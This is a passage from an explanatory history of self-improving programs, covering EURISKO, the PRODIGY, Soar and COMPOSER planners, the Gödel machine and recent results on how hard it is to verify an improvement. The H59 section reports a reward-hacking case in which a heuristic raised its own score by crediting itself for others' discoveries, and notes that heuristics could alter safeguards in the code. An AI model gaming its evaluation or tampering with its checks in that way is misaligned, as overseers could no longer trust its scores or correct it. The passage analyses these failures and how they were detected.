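About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. One successful device calculated two logical functions at once and became the basic building block for EURISKO's later designs. Another discovery, a very small memory cell, came from a programming error. EURISKO had removed part of a test, and the program then treated the left and right edges of the chip as neighbours. The design would work only if built on a Möbius strip, a loop with a half-twist. The chip work also produced a few useful heuristics, such as running the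 wires in alternate metal layers at right angles to each other. It took about ten times as much computing as the fleet designs.

### The cost of testing a rule

EURISKO's records showed that heuristics took much longer to run on other heuristics than on ordinary concepts. Lenat thought this should have been obvious. A program can test a concept by looking at examples of it, but to test a heuristic, it may have to use the heuristic to create a dozen concepts and then test them. He estimated that testing a heuristic takes about ten times as much work as testing a concept. By the same reasoning, testing a heuristic for writing heuristics would take about ten times as much work again.

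Even a dozen concepts provide little evidence. Suppose the rate at which an old heuristic produces good concepts is known, and EURISKO has to test whether a new version does better. Under the formula 8σ²/Δ², 12 trials are enough to detect a difference of about 40 percentage points, but detecting a difference of five points could take 800. EURISKO considered about two concepts an hour in the mathematics run, so it would need 400 hours, most of the run, to judge one change to one heuristic with 800 trials.

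A machine a thousand times as fast could do the same test in 24 minutes. But the extra speed helps only if EURISKO's ratings correctly identify which of the 800 concepts are good. Faster hardware would not correct a bias in those ratings.

### H59 and the protected code

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see why it scored so well. He watched it closely and found that whenever EURISKO made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO rewarded heuristics for their discoveries, so H59's Worth rose although it had discovered nothing.

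Running EURISKO for longer would not have corrected this error, because H59 gained more undeserved credit each time another heuristic produced a good conjecture. Lenat found the problem by studying what H59 did rather than its score.

The problem was hard to fix because heuristics could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. This stopped heuristics from tampering with the evaluation, but it could not make the evaluation more accurate. Tampering was less of a risk with Traveller fleets, which could exploit a loophole in the battle rules but could not change the rules or the record of who had won.

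In another case, EURISKO produced a heuristic under which all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and EURISKO happened to delete it early, before it could do much damage.

### Lenat's explanation: the wrong representation

Lenat believed that EURISKO's early attempts to change its heuristics failed because of how he had written the heuristics. He did not think that evaluation was the main problem. On his account, the hit rate was low, meaning that most of the candidates were bad, however well the program could test them.

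AM and EURISKO were written in LISP, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. AM's definition of a set of sets took only a couple of lines. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a definition of a list of lists, which is also a meaningful concept. Small changes to short mathematical definitions often produced meaningful concepts like this. As AM built new concepts from old ones, its definitions grew to half a page, and random changes were much less likely to make sense.

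Twenty building blocks can form 8,000 three-block expressions but about ten trillion ten-block ones, so blind changes to long definitions rarely produce anything useful unless useful expressions are common.

Each early heuristic had an IF part and a THEN part, some of which filled more than a page. When EURISKO changed them, the results were almost always useless or harmful. Over six years, Lenat divided the two parts into dozens of specialised slots. For example, many heuristics printed a message at the end, so he created a slot for that. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to three, and the program could use the slot to predict what kind of code it held. Lenat reports that a high percentage of changes then produced good heuristics. EURISKO also created slots of its own, about one for every seven heuristics it found.

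EURISKO's work on LISP programs fits this explanation. In LISP, EQUAL tests whether two structures have the same contents, and EQ, which is faster, tests whether they are the same object in memory. EURISKO sometimes improved its own code by replacing EQUAL with EQ, but most such replacements caused bugs. Lenat compared large programs to carefully balanced structures that almost any random change would upset. EURISKO succeeded only with functions he had already divided into slots.

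This is good evidence that the representation mattered, but not that it was the only obstacle. The program changed in other ways during those six years, and Lenat gives no hit rates for heuristics before and after the change in representation. In mathematics, the improved program still found no powerful heuristics specific to the field. Better slots made a change to a heuristic more likely to be meaningful, but EURISKO still had to find out whether the change was useful.

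Lenat's conditions for a suitable subject include both concerns. He thought that a program like EURISKO would do best where:

- people had explored the subject as little as possible;
- the program could carry out experiments or simulate them;
- there were too many possibilities for people to search by hand, but useful ones were not too rare;
- there were many kinds of objects and operations, with clear relationships between them;
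- there were many useful rules of thumb but no good exact methods;
- the program had ways to propose candidates, reject poor ones early and evaluate the rest;
- the representation suited the subject.

The second condition rules out a lot of science. Lenat noted that a program might propose experiments in molecular genetics, but someone would have to carry them out and report the results. Simulating the experiments avoids this delay but limits what the program can discover. In a simulation that follows Newton's laws, a program may rediscover those laws but will never find Einstein's.

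Traveller and chip design came closest to meeting all the conditions, and they were also the subjects where EURISKO did best. Lenat admitted that this argument was circular. He had derived the conditions from EURISKO's successes and failures, so testing them would require new subjects.

### The dispute over AM

Lenat had to explain AM's success and EURISKO's difficulties after the fact, and other researchers questioned how much anyone could learn from such explanations. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that much AI research consisted of large, impressive-looking programs whose theoretical content was often unclear. They used AM as their example and called its techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Readers can't build on a program without knowing which parts of it produced its results.

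Lenat replied with his colleague John Seely Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They wrote that AM's ultimate limitation was apparently its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the subjects it opened up, and they attributed AM's success to the close match between LISP and mathematics. This match helps explain why AM's changes often produced meaningful concepts, but it explains less about how AM picked out the important ones. Lenat had acknowledged this difficulty in a 1978 chapter, *Evaluating AM*, where he wrote that AM was very hard to judge because it had no goal.

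The computer scientist Tom Dietterich considered AM a success because its behaviour was new and interesting, but a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded or failed. Researchers have since recovered EURISKO's code, but at the time the best way to check it was to build a similar program.

Ken Haase, a researcher at MIT, reports in *Discovery Systems* (1986) that he built a program called Cyrano using Lenat's publications, conversations with Lenat and some hours of using EURISKO. His first version copied most of EURISKO's design and reproduced about half of AM's reported performance, though he does not explain how he measured this. The result suggests that AM's published results did not depend entirely on undisclosed tricks.

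Haase agreed with Lenat and Brown about representation but thought their explanation was incomplete. He pointed out that multiplication was only one step from AM's starting concepts and divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He was more impressed that AM had defined numbers and primes, because it could then use them to find other concepts.

A second paper by Haase, *Discovery Systems* (1987), described discovery as a cycle in which a program forms new concepts, studies them and uses them to form more. If the program can combine any two of 100 concepts, it has 10,000 ordered pairs to try. If it can reuse all the results, the next round has 100 million pairs. A program that cannot reuse its results will soon run out of combinations to try, but reuse creates so many that the program needs a good way to choose among them.

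AM could not repeat its most important step. It had found a test for whether two lists were the same size, and an operation called CANONIZE looked for a way to turn lists of the same size into identical lists. CANONIZE replaced every element with the letter T, so any list of three things became TTT. Lenat recognised these rows of Ts as numbers and gave them that name. But AM used CANONIZE only once, because the operation worked by spotting simple changes to lists, such as different elements or a different order, and a row of Ts had no such differences left to find.

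Cyrano's version would instead group all lists of the same size into an explicit class, which the program could study like any other concept. Haase hoped it might then find new patterns among numbers. He still agreed with Lenat that such a program would eventually have to improve its own heuristics, because the best way to search changes as new concepts accumulate.

Cyrano still had to choose among the new concepts. It could reject a way of grouping objects if the groups overlapped too much to distinguish anything, but this test was little help in predicting whether a grouping would lead to further discoveries. Haase wrote in 1987 that Cyrano had not yet advanced far enough to show how a program should make that choice.

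## Planners that learned rules and became slower

EURISKO had no simple measure of whether a new heuristic was an improvement. Planning programs had a clearer measure, because a useful rule should reduce the time a planner needs to solve problems. In the 1980s researchers built planners that generated their own rules, but the rules sometimes made the planners slower.

A planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. At each step it has to choose which goal to work on, which action to use and which objects to use it on. A bad choice can start a long search that never reaches the goal. A control rule makes the planner select, reject or prefer an option, so each new rule changes how the program searches.

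### From one solved problem to a rule

Suppose three blocks, A, B and C, lie on a table. A robot arm can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The planner has two goals, to put A on B and to put B on C. It starts by putting A on B. Now it cannot lift B, so it has to take A off, put B on C and then put A back on B. This takes four moves when two would have been enough.

Explanation-based learning turns this mistake into a rule. The program uses its descriptions of the actions to work out why the first move was a mistake. Putting B on C requires lifting B, lifting B requires a clear top, and A was in the way. The explanation does not depend on the names of the blocks or on what else is on the table, so the program can replace the names with variables:

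If the goals include "x on y" and "y on z", and y is not yet on z, work on "y on z" first.

A planner can learn the rule from one example because the rule follows logically from the descriptions of the actions, so if those descriptions are right, the rule is correct for any set of blocks. A satisfiability solver does something similar when it turns a conflict into a learned clause.

The descriptions already imply everything in the rule, so its only purpose is to save time. The test of a new rule is therefore whether it makes the planner faster.

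### When a correct rule costs too much

Before a planner can follow a rule, it has to check whether the rule's conditions hold, a step called matching. With ten goals, the planner could have to compare 90 ordered pairs of goals to match the rule about blocks, and it may have to do this every time it chooses a goal. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987) stated in *Acquiring effective search control rules* that a rule is useful only if applying it saves more time in total than the planner spends checking whether it applies. Researchers call the difficulty of meeting this condition the utility problem.

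Steven Minton studied the problem with a planner called PRODIGY. He defined the value of a rule as

utility = (average savings × application frequency) − average match cost.

Consider two correct rules with these invented figures:

| | Common rule | Rare rule |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved when the rule applies | 200 ms | 2,000 ms |
| Share of checks in which it applies | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average saving per check | 20 ms | 2 ms |
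| Match cost per check | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Utility per check | +15 ms | −8 ms |

The rare rule saves ten times as much time as the common rule whenever it applies, but it makes the planner slower overall. Over 10,000 checks, the common rule saves 150 seconds and the rare rule adds 80.

These values depend on the mix of problems. If the mix changes so that the rare rule applies 1% of the time, the average saving rises to 20 milliseconds and the utility to +10, even though the rule and the program stay the same.

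A rule that slows a planner would slow it by the same percentage on a faster computer. If the machine is a thousand times as fast, the time the rule saves and the time spent matching it both shrink by a factor of about a thousand.

### What PRODIGY kept

PRODIGY monitored each new rule while solving problems and discarded the rule if matching it took more time than it was estimated to save. According to Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated.

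Minton tested PRODIGY on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. The rules that PRODIGY kept made it two to three times as fast, which was close to the improvement from rules that people had written. He also examined how much it helped to discard rules of low utility and to rewrite rules in a compressed form that took less computation to match. Zito-Wolf reports that both were critical to PRODIGY's performance, so learning correct rules was not enough on its own.

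A gain of two to three times is small for a rule that removes options, because such a rule should help more as problems get longer. Reducing the choices at each step from three to two makes a ten-step search about 58 times smaller and a 20-step search more than 3,000 times smaller. Zito-Wolf noted that Minton's results did not clearly show the benefit growing in this way.

PRODIGY's estimates of utility were also rough. It directly measured how long each rule took to match, but it used a single example to estimate how much time the rule saved, then counted that amount every time the rule applied. Suppose a rule saved 500 milliseconds on the first problem but usually saves 20. PRODIGY would overestimate the time saved by a factor of 25 for as long as it kept that figure.

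The choice of training problems also mattered. Minton made them harder as training went on, because PRODIGY tended to learn better rules from simple problems. Complicated problems often led to rules too specific to be of much use. The experiments therefore show what PRODIGY could learn from problems presented in a good order, which a planner in practical use may not receive.

### Expensive chunks in Soar

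Newell, who had helped design the Logic Theorist, later worked on Soar, a system that he and his colleagues hoped would become capable of general intelligence. When Soar's rules did not determine what to do next, it set up a subgoal and searched for an answer. It then stored the answer as a new rule, called a chunk, whose conditions were the facts that the answer depended on. When a similar situation arose, Soar could use the chunk instead of searching again.

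Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, compared Soar's performance before and after learning on eight tasks. An action here is a single operation by one of Soar's rules:

| Task | Chunks learned | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speed-up in matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-puzzle | 11 | 6.5 times | 6.7 times | 0.99 |
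| Two queens | 3 | 5.2 times | 17 times | 0.32 |
| Grid | 14 | 13.5 times | 17 times | 0.85 |
| Magic square | 5 | 6.6 times | 25 times | 0.25 |
| Syllogisms | 10 | 11.6 times | 1.1 times | 10.3 |
| Monkey and bananas | 4 | 6.2 times | 1.2 times | 5.2 |
| Water jugs | 11 | 9.1 times | 1.8 times | 5.2 |
| Farmer | 14 | 11.1 times | 2.2 times | 5.0 |

After learning, Soar needed far fewer actions on every task, but on the magic square, five chunks (learned rules) made matching take four times as long overall. A researcher who counted only actions would have missed this slowdown and concluded that learning always helped.

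A single chunk could take a very long time to match, so the problem was not the number of chunks. For example, a rule for recognising a two-step route might have three conditions: the current position is x, x connects to z, and z connects to y. If every point has four neighbours, the program may have to consider four values of z and 16 combinations of z and y. A similar rule for ten-step routes could involve more than a million combinations. Matching a chunk is NP-hard in the worst case, so it is at least as hard as satisfiability.

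Learning had moved the search into rule matching. Soar could use its knowledge to guide an ordinary search, but it could not guide or stop the matching of a rule. A learned rule, called a chunk, could therefore replace a short, well-guided search with a long, unguided one.

Expensive chunks were rare. Tambe and colleagues found them in only four of the several dozen tasks in Soar's history, and all four are in the table. But Soar had no way to delete a chunk, and nobody could guarantee that the next one would be quick to match.

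They restricted the language in which people described tasks to Soar, so that the time to match a chunk could grow only in proportion to its length. This made some tasks more awkward to describe. The restriction guaranteed that chunks would be quick to match but not that they would be useful, although case studies suggested that Soar usually still benefited. When matching takes almost no time, even a useless chunk does little harm, so the program has less need to test each one.

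### Rules that pass separately and fail together

Researchers who kept a more powerful rule language had to measure utility, and they could not safely measure each rule on its own. Suppose that two rules both recognise the same dead end, which costs the planner an average of 100 milliseconds per problem. Each rule takes 60 milliseconds to match:

| Rules in use | Time saved | Match cost | Net gain |
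|---|---|---|---|
| First rule only | 100 ms | 60 ms | +40 ms |
| Second rule only | 100 ms | 60 ms | +40 ms |
| Both rules | 100 ms | 120 ms | −20 ms |

Each of the two rules passes its own test, but a planner with both is slower than a planner with neither. Measuring each rule separately, however accurately, would not reveal this. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 20 candidate rules can form more than a million sets.

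PRODIGY ignored these interactions. Gratch and DeJong (1992) reported in *COMPOSER* that PRODIGY's rules could make a planner up to ten times slower than it had been before learning. They built COMPOSER to replace PRODIGY's acceptance test but kept the part that proposed rules.

### How COMPOSER tested a rule

COMPOSER judged a rule by its incremental utility, which is the change in average solving time when the planner adds the rule to those it already has. It went through a random sample of training problems once, repeating these steps:

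1. Solve the next problem using only the rules adopted so far.
2. Propose new candidate rules from the record of the search.
3. Calculate how much time each candidate would have saved on this problem, and subtract the time spent matching it.
4. Reject any candidate whose average result is clearly negative. If any are clearly positive, adopt the one with the highest average.
5. After adopting a rule, discard the measurements of all the other candidates, because they describe the planner as it was before the change.

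COMPOSER could measure 20 candidate rules by solving each problem once, instead of 21 times (once with the current rules and once with each candidate added). While the planner searched, it matched every candidate but did not apply any of them. Afterwards, COMPOSER found the parts of the search that each candidate would have cut off and added up the time spent there. The run was slower than usual because the planner spent time matching the candidates without using them to shorten the search.

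To decide when a result was clear, COMPOSER used a sequential test, as Fishtest does. Let X̄ be a rule's average utility over n problems and V its standard deviation, with a small correction for short samples. At the 90% confidence level that Gratch and DeJong chose, COMPOSER made its decision once

n > 2.7V²/X̄²,

or in other words, once the average was more than about 1.64 standard errors from zero. A rule that saves half a second on average, with a standard deviation of two seconds, needs about 44 problems. Each adoption restarts the count for the remaining candidates, so 100 training problems might be enough to adopt two such rules in succession.

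The guarantee was approximate. For each rule, the estimate had about a 10% chance of being wrong by more than the rule's true utility. A harmful rule would pass about 5% of the time, because only overestimates can make it look useful. Gratch and DeJong acknowledged that testing many candidates raises the overall error rate, but they had not found the effect significant in practice. COMPOSER also repeated the test after every problem, which gives a rule with almost no effect many chances to pass by luck, though adopting such a rule does little harm.

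### Results and the price of more certainty

Gratch and DeJong compared COMPOSER with other systems on three sets of problems. One was Minton's robot domain. The other two, AB-WORLD and BIN-WORLD, were domains in which earlier studies had found that PRODIGY learned harmful rules, so the comparison was a hard one for PRODIGY. Every system used the same method to propose rules, and the differences in the results therefore came from how they chose which rules to keep. Each system trained on 100 problems and then solved 100 new ones, and the researchers averaged the results of eight such trials. These are the solving times for the new problems in the two harder domains:

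| System | AB-WORLD | BIN-WORLD |
|---|---|---|
| Planner without learned rules | 266 seconds | 346 seconds |
| PRODIGY's acceptance test | 311 seconds | About 6,000 seconds |
| COMPOSER | 210 seconds | 346 seconds |

COMPOSER made the planner 21% faster in AB-WORLD, where PRODIGY's test made it 17% slower. It also found useful rules in the robot domain. In BIN-WORLD, PRODIGY's test made the planner about 17 times slower. None of the proposed rules seemed to improve performance there, and COMPOSER adopted none, so the planner's speed did not change. A reliable test prevented a slowdown, but speeding up the planner also required good candidate rules.

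Training with COMPOSER usually took slightly longer than with PRODIGY. In BIN-WORLD it took less time, because COMPOSER quickly rejected a rule that was very slow to evaluate, while PRODIGY kept it.

A stricter test was far more costly. Greiner and Cohen had designed a method called PALO, which limits the total chance of error over all the changes a program adopts. Where COMPOSER relied on the variation it observed, PALO allowed for the largest saving or loss that a rule could produce. In the version that Gratch and DeJong tested, a rule passed once

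n > 2(λ/X̄)² ln(Cs²π²/3δ).

Here λ is the largest possible effect on one problem, C is the maximum number of candidates, s is one more than the number of rules already adopted, and δ is the permitted error rate. For AB-WORLD, Gratch and DeJong set λ to 15 seconds and C to 30. With δ at 10%, the first rule to save an average of half a second would need about 12,400 problems. COMPOSER would need 44 if the standard deviation is two seconds. At AB-WORLD's average of 2.7 seconds per problem, solving 12,400 problems would take more than nine hours, while solving 44 would take two minutes.

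PALO adopted no rules within 100 problems, so Gratch and DeJong let it run until it adopted one or reached 10,000 problems. In AB-WORLD, that one rule made the planner faster than COMPOSER's rules did. COMPOSER tends to adopt rules with steady savings, because they pass its test after fewer problems. A rule that saves an average of half a second with a standard deviation of one second needs 11 problems, while a rule that saves an average of one second with a standard deviation of five seconds needs 68. COMPOSER may adopt the first rule before it has enough evidence for the second.

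More computing power would have helped with this part of the problem. A computer a thousand times as fast would do PALO's nine hours of computation in about 33 seconds.

### Predicting utility without measuring it

A program could avoid this extra work if it could recognise a useful rule by its form. In *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, Etzioni (1990) proposed that PRODIGY's success depended on finding nonrecursive explanations. A recursive explanation uses a concept to explain another case of the same concept. For example, block A is above block C if A sits on block B and B is above C. A planner that explains a tower of five blocks this way might learn a long rule that fits only towers of five. Etzioni's program STATIC, which produced rules by analysing the definition of a problem, matched PRODIGY's performance in each of Minton's domains.

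Gratch and DeJong tested this criterion separately with a version of PRODIGY that kept every rule with a nonrecursive explanation and rejected the rest. It had the worst results in all three domains. The best rules were nonrecursive, but so were many harmful ones, including the rule that caused most of the slowdown in BIN-WORLD. Etzioni had reported that STATIC did better than PRODIGY in AB-WORLD, and Gratch and DeJong attributed this to the different rules that STATIC proposed. The form of an explanation could help a program propose better rules, but the program still had to measure their effect on performance.

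### What COMPOSER could not measure

COMPOSER could measure every candidate in a single run only when the rules removed options. With such a rule, the planner searches only part of what it would have searched anyway, so the record of the original search contains all the necessary data. A rule that reorders choices, such as the one about stacking blocks, may lead the planner to paths it never tried. To time those paths, COMPOSER would have had to run the planner again, perhaps many times for one problem. Gratch and DeJong switched off these preference rules in two of their three domains, and PRODIGY's results there also improved without them.

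COMPOSER also added one rule at a time, so it could miss two rules that are useful only together. In *An Analysis of Learning to Plan as a Search Problem* (1992), Gratch and DeJong described such simplifications as a trade-off between the efficiency of learning and its effectiveness.

The guarantee covered only problems from the same distribution as the training sample. If a planner trains on small towers and then has to build large ones, the test results may be precise but apply to the wrong mix of problems.

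Neither COMPOSER nor PALO compared the time spent learning with the benefits. COMPOSER's rules saved about 0.56 seconds per problem in AB-WORLD, so if an extra hour of training found another improvement of that size, the planner would have to solve about 6,400 problems to make up the hour.

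## The Gödel machine: requiring proof that a change is an improvement

COMPOSER needed dozens of problems to evaluate one rule, and the result applied only to problems like those in its sample. A proof needs no trials and can cover every case. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

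Schmidhuber argued that a self-improving program needs proofs because it cannot fully test every change. If its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime, fully testing one new version takes a whole lifetime. His group's earlier programs used a compromise called the success-story algorithm, which undid a change unless the program had earned rewards faster since making it. This measured the change's effects so far, not the future effects that a proof would concern.

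### How the machine works

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. The solver deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot. The searcher looks for useful rewrites of any part of the software, including itself. It starts with axioms about:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the machine's memory;
- the software, including the searcher's own code;
- the environment, including the probabilities of different responses to the machine's actions;
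- the goal, in the form of a utility function, which gives the expected future reward after subtracting costs such as computing time;
- arithmetic, probability and logic.

The machine then repeats these steps:

1. The searcher runs a small program that writes a proof. This program can add an axiom, apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, or record something it has read from the machine's memory. It has no instruction that could add an invalid line.
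2. The small program also writes a candidate rewrite.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends with a target theorem. This theorem states that running the candidate at a certain time has a higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is.
4. If the proof does end this way, and there is still time to make the switch, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace the solver, the searcher or both.

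The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is useful according to the current one. If the axioms define success correctly, this requirement should block changes like EURISKO's H59, which raised its own score without discovering anything.

### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Suppose the machine has 1,000 hours left and its solver earns 10 points an hour. The searcher has found a rewrite that would earn 12 points an hour. In another 100 hours, it would find one that earns 15.

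| Choice | Total points |
|---|---|
| Switch now and delete the searcher | 1,000 × 12 = 12,000 |
| Keep the old solver until the search finishes | 100 × 10 + 900 × 15 = 14,500 |
| Switch now and keep searching | 100 × 12 + 900 × 15 = 14,700 |

If the axioms are true, the machine cannot prove that it should switch now and delete the searcher, because leaving the software alone would earn more. It may be able to prove that it should switch now and keep searching.

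Schmidhuber's optimality theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the utility function is formally defined and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they do not lead to a contradiction. Under these assumptions, any rewrite the machine carries out has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, because the value of waiting already includes every rewrite the searcher might find later.

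This guarantee compares a rewrite only with what this particular searcher would find, not with the best possible program. The machine may also never find a rewrite it can prove useful.

Consistency is also not enough in practice, because consistent axioms can still be false. If a robot's axioms understate how much fuel it uses, it may correctly derive that a long trip is worthwhile, then run out of fuel on the way. More computing power would not remove this bias. Lean has the same limitation when it accepts a valid proof of a mistranslated theorem.

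### Cheap to check, expensive to find

As in Lean, checking a proof is easy, but finding one can take far longer. Schmidhuber's initial searcher tries all possible proof-writing programs and spends more time on the shorter ones. If there are K possible instructions and the right program has a length of l instructions, the search can take roughly

K^l

times as long as running that program alone. With 32 instructions and a program of length 20, this is about 10³⁰. If the right program ran in a microsecond, the search could take about 40 quadrillion years. A computer a thousand times as fast could search for programs only two instructions longer in the same time.

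Schmidhuber proved that this method is optimal in the sense that the factor K^l stays the same however hard the theorem is. He also wrote that the constant factors in related methods are typically much larger than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. He hoped that a Gödel machine would reduce its own constant factor by rewriting its searcher, but the original, slow searcher would still have to find the first proof. He ends the paper by asking which useful theorems people should supply at the start so that the machine does not have to prove them itself.

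Some changes should be fairly easy to prove useful. If a rewrite makes part of the searcher twice as fast without changing its results, the machine only has to prove that the rewrite will save more time than the switch takes. It doesn't have to calculate its expected lifetime reward.

Nobody knows a practical way to prove most improvements to a chess program. Stockfish's developers can detect a gain of 2 Elo with about 120,000 games. To prove the same gain, a machine would have to show from the rules of chess and the code of both versions that the new one scores better on average. A robot in an uncertain world would also need axioms that describe its surroundings well enough to support a proof.

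Requiring a proof removes noise from the evaluation but lowers the hit rate, because the searcher has to find both a good change and a proof that it is good.

### Attempts to build one

In a later paper, *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber wrote that no practical implementation existed yet. Building one would probably require choosing the axioms and the initial searcher carefully.

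Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, described his work on implementing the Gödel machine to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. He had built Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and memory. Sleight divides the program's work into tiny blocks and can pause between any two of them, so on an ordinary desktop computer the program has about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. A program can break itself by changing its own code or memory, but it cannot crash the system that runs it.

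Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. He was still working on a formal description of how the system runs, which the searcher would need for its proofs. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work. They normally reason about something that stays fixed, but a Gödel machine has to reason about a running program that includes the prover itself.

Löb's theorem was another possible obstacle. Suppose the machine evaluates a rewrite that slightly changes its searcher. The new searcher will approve further rewrites based on its own proofs, so the machine has to establish that whatever the new searcher proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove this in general even about itself. It can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only when it can already prove S. Schmidhuber had written that a proof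 in favour of one rewrite also covers all the later rewrites it leads to, but Löb's theorem may make such proofs hard to obtain.

Steunebrink did not report that his system had proved any rewrite useful. He doubted that someone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait for it to improve itself. He expected that people would have to teach, test and correct such systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent self-modifying program, judges changes to its own code by test scores instead of proofs.

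### Is checking a program easier than writing one?

Researchers often say that checking an answer is easier than finding it, as in satisfiability and formal proof. Critics reply that people chose these problems because their answers are easy to check.

Their standard counterexample is a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no procedure can determine for every program whether it halts. For example, a program could go through the even numbers above 2 and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, and nobody knows whether it is.

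Defenders answer that the person checking can reject any program that does not obviously halt and ask for another, or can demand a proof. This works if any halting program is acceptable. But a self-improving program that rejects every unclear change will also reject some good ones, and if it demands proofs, it needs some way to find them.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. A single input that makes a program fail is enough to show that it has a fault, but showing that it has no fault requires covering every input it might receive. Even if the input is a single 64-bit number, testing every possibility at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. A proof can cover all the inputs at once, but it may be hard to find. Showing that a change improves a program is more like showing that a program has no fault, because it depends on all the inputs the program will receive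 in future.

### No automatic test can be perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, a recent preprint by Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), proves that any general automatic test will sometimes accept a change that is not an improvement, or sometimes reject one that is.

In their simplest case, a program succeeds if it outputs 1 when given the input 0. It fails if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Let the current program output 0, so that any program that succeeds is an improvement. The candidate contains a copy of the test, runs it on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

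| Verdict on the candidate | Candidate's output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | The test accepted a failure |
| Reject | 1 | The test rejected an improvement |

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The result holds under these conditions:

- the test is a program that always reaches a verdict;
- it has to be right about every possible program, including programs that contain the test;
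- candidates can run for any length of time;
- the score depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs;
- at least one possible program scores higher than another.

The theorem does not directly cover a planner's speed, because two programs with the same outputs can take different amounts of time.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this first result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can determine about other programs. They then consider an easier task, in which a program must pick an improvement from a list of candidates whenever the list contains one. The program can read the code that generates the list. This is also impossible, because the list might start with a candidate that fails if the program picks it and succeeds otherwise, followed only by copies of the current program.

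Letting the test make random choices does not solve the problem, even if it may be wrong up to a third of the time on each candidate. An ordinary program could try every possible sequence of coin flips and take the more likely verdict, which would give a perfect test. Hiding the test makes it harder for someone to construct a candidate that fools it, but such a candidate still exists. The theorems do not apply to a test that consults a person.

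These are worst-case results, and they do not show how often a test would give the wrong result for an ordinary change. They also cannot explain why EURISKO stalled while Stockfish improved, because they apply to both programs. Stockfish's developers make steady progress with a test that sometimes accepts useless changes and rejects good ones.

A test can easily avoid one kind of error by rejecting everything or accepting everything. The Gödel machine is a more useful compromise. If its axioms are true, it accepts only improvements, but it misses infinitely many of them. A program could list all the changes that have proofs by working through every possible proof, but no program can list all the real improvements, because it would have to confirm that some current programs never succeed. The number of missed improvements must be infinite, because otherwise a program could list every improvement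 by adding the missing ones to the list of proven changes.

### What a time limit restores

Both guarantees become possible if the test sets in advance a maximum number of candidates, a time limit for generating each one and a time limit for running it. The test can then try every candidate and compare the results. With 1,000 candidates and one second to run each, this takes about 17 minutes, plus the time to generate them. A candidate can no longer make the result wrong by running a copy of the test, because the full test takes longer than the time limit for one candidate.

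The guarantees apply only to success within the time limit. Moser and colleagues show how a program could pass this test repeatedly while getting worse. In a version of their example with ten tasks, the original program solves all ten, but too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast and gives up on another:

| Updates accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Never solved | Total solved |
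|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The measured score rises from zero to five while the program loses half of its abilities. This constructed example shows that such a decline is possible, but not that it is common. Repeating the same test would not reveal the loss, but an occasional test with a longer time limit would. More computing power can therefore help with this kind of bias if the tester uses it for longer runs.

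### Faster search and wider search

A program that solves more problems after an update may only have become better at finding answers it could already produce. In the preprint *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) distinguishes this from an update that makes new answers possible.

Lu tested the difference on small logical programs, the largest of which have eight true-or-false inputs. In these, four operators each combine two inputs, two more combine the four results, and a last one combines the remaining two into the output. Each operator is AND, OR or XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The search starts with every operator set to AND and has to find a program that gives the right output for all 256 combinations of inputs.

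A blind search submitted one candidate after another to an exact checker. A guided search remembered the input on which each rejected candidate had failed and skipped later candidates that gave the wrong output for it. These are the average numbers of checks:

| Operators the search may change | Possible programs | Blind search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round only | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
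| All seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

The guided search needed about a hundredth as many checks when it could change all seven operators, but both searches could find the same programs. The saving in total computation was smaller, because the guided search had to compare the candidates it skipped with the failures it had stored.

Allowing more operators to be changed had a different effect. Suppose the output should be true if the first four inputs are all true or the last four are all true. When the first four are true and the last four are false, the right output is true. But AND, OR and XOR all give false when both inputs are false, so the second half of the tournament produces false. If the final operator must stay AND, the program also outputs false. A longer or faster search can't help, because all 81 programs get this case wrong.

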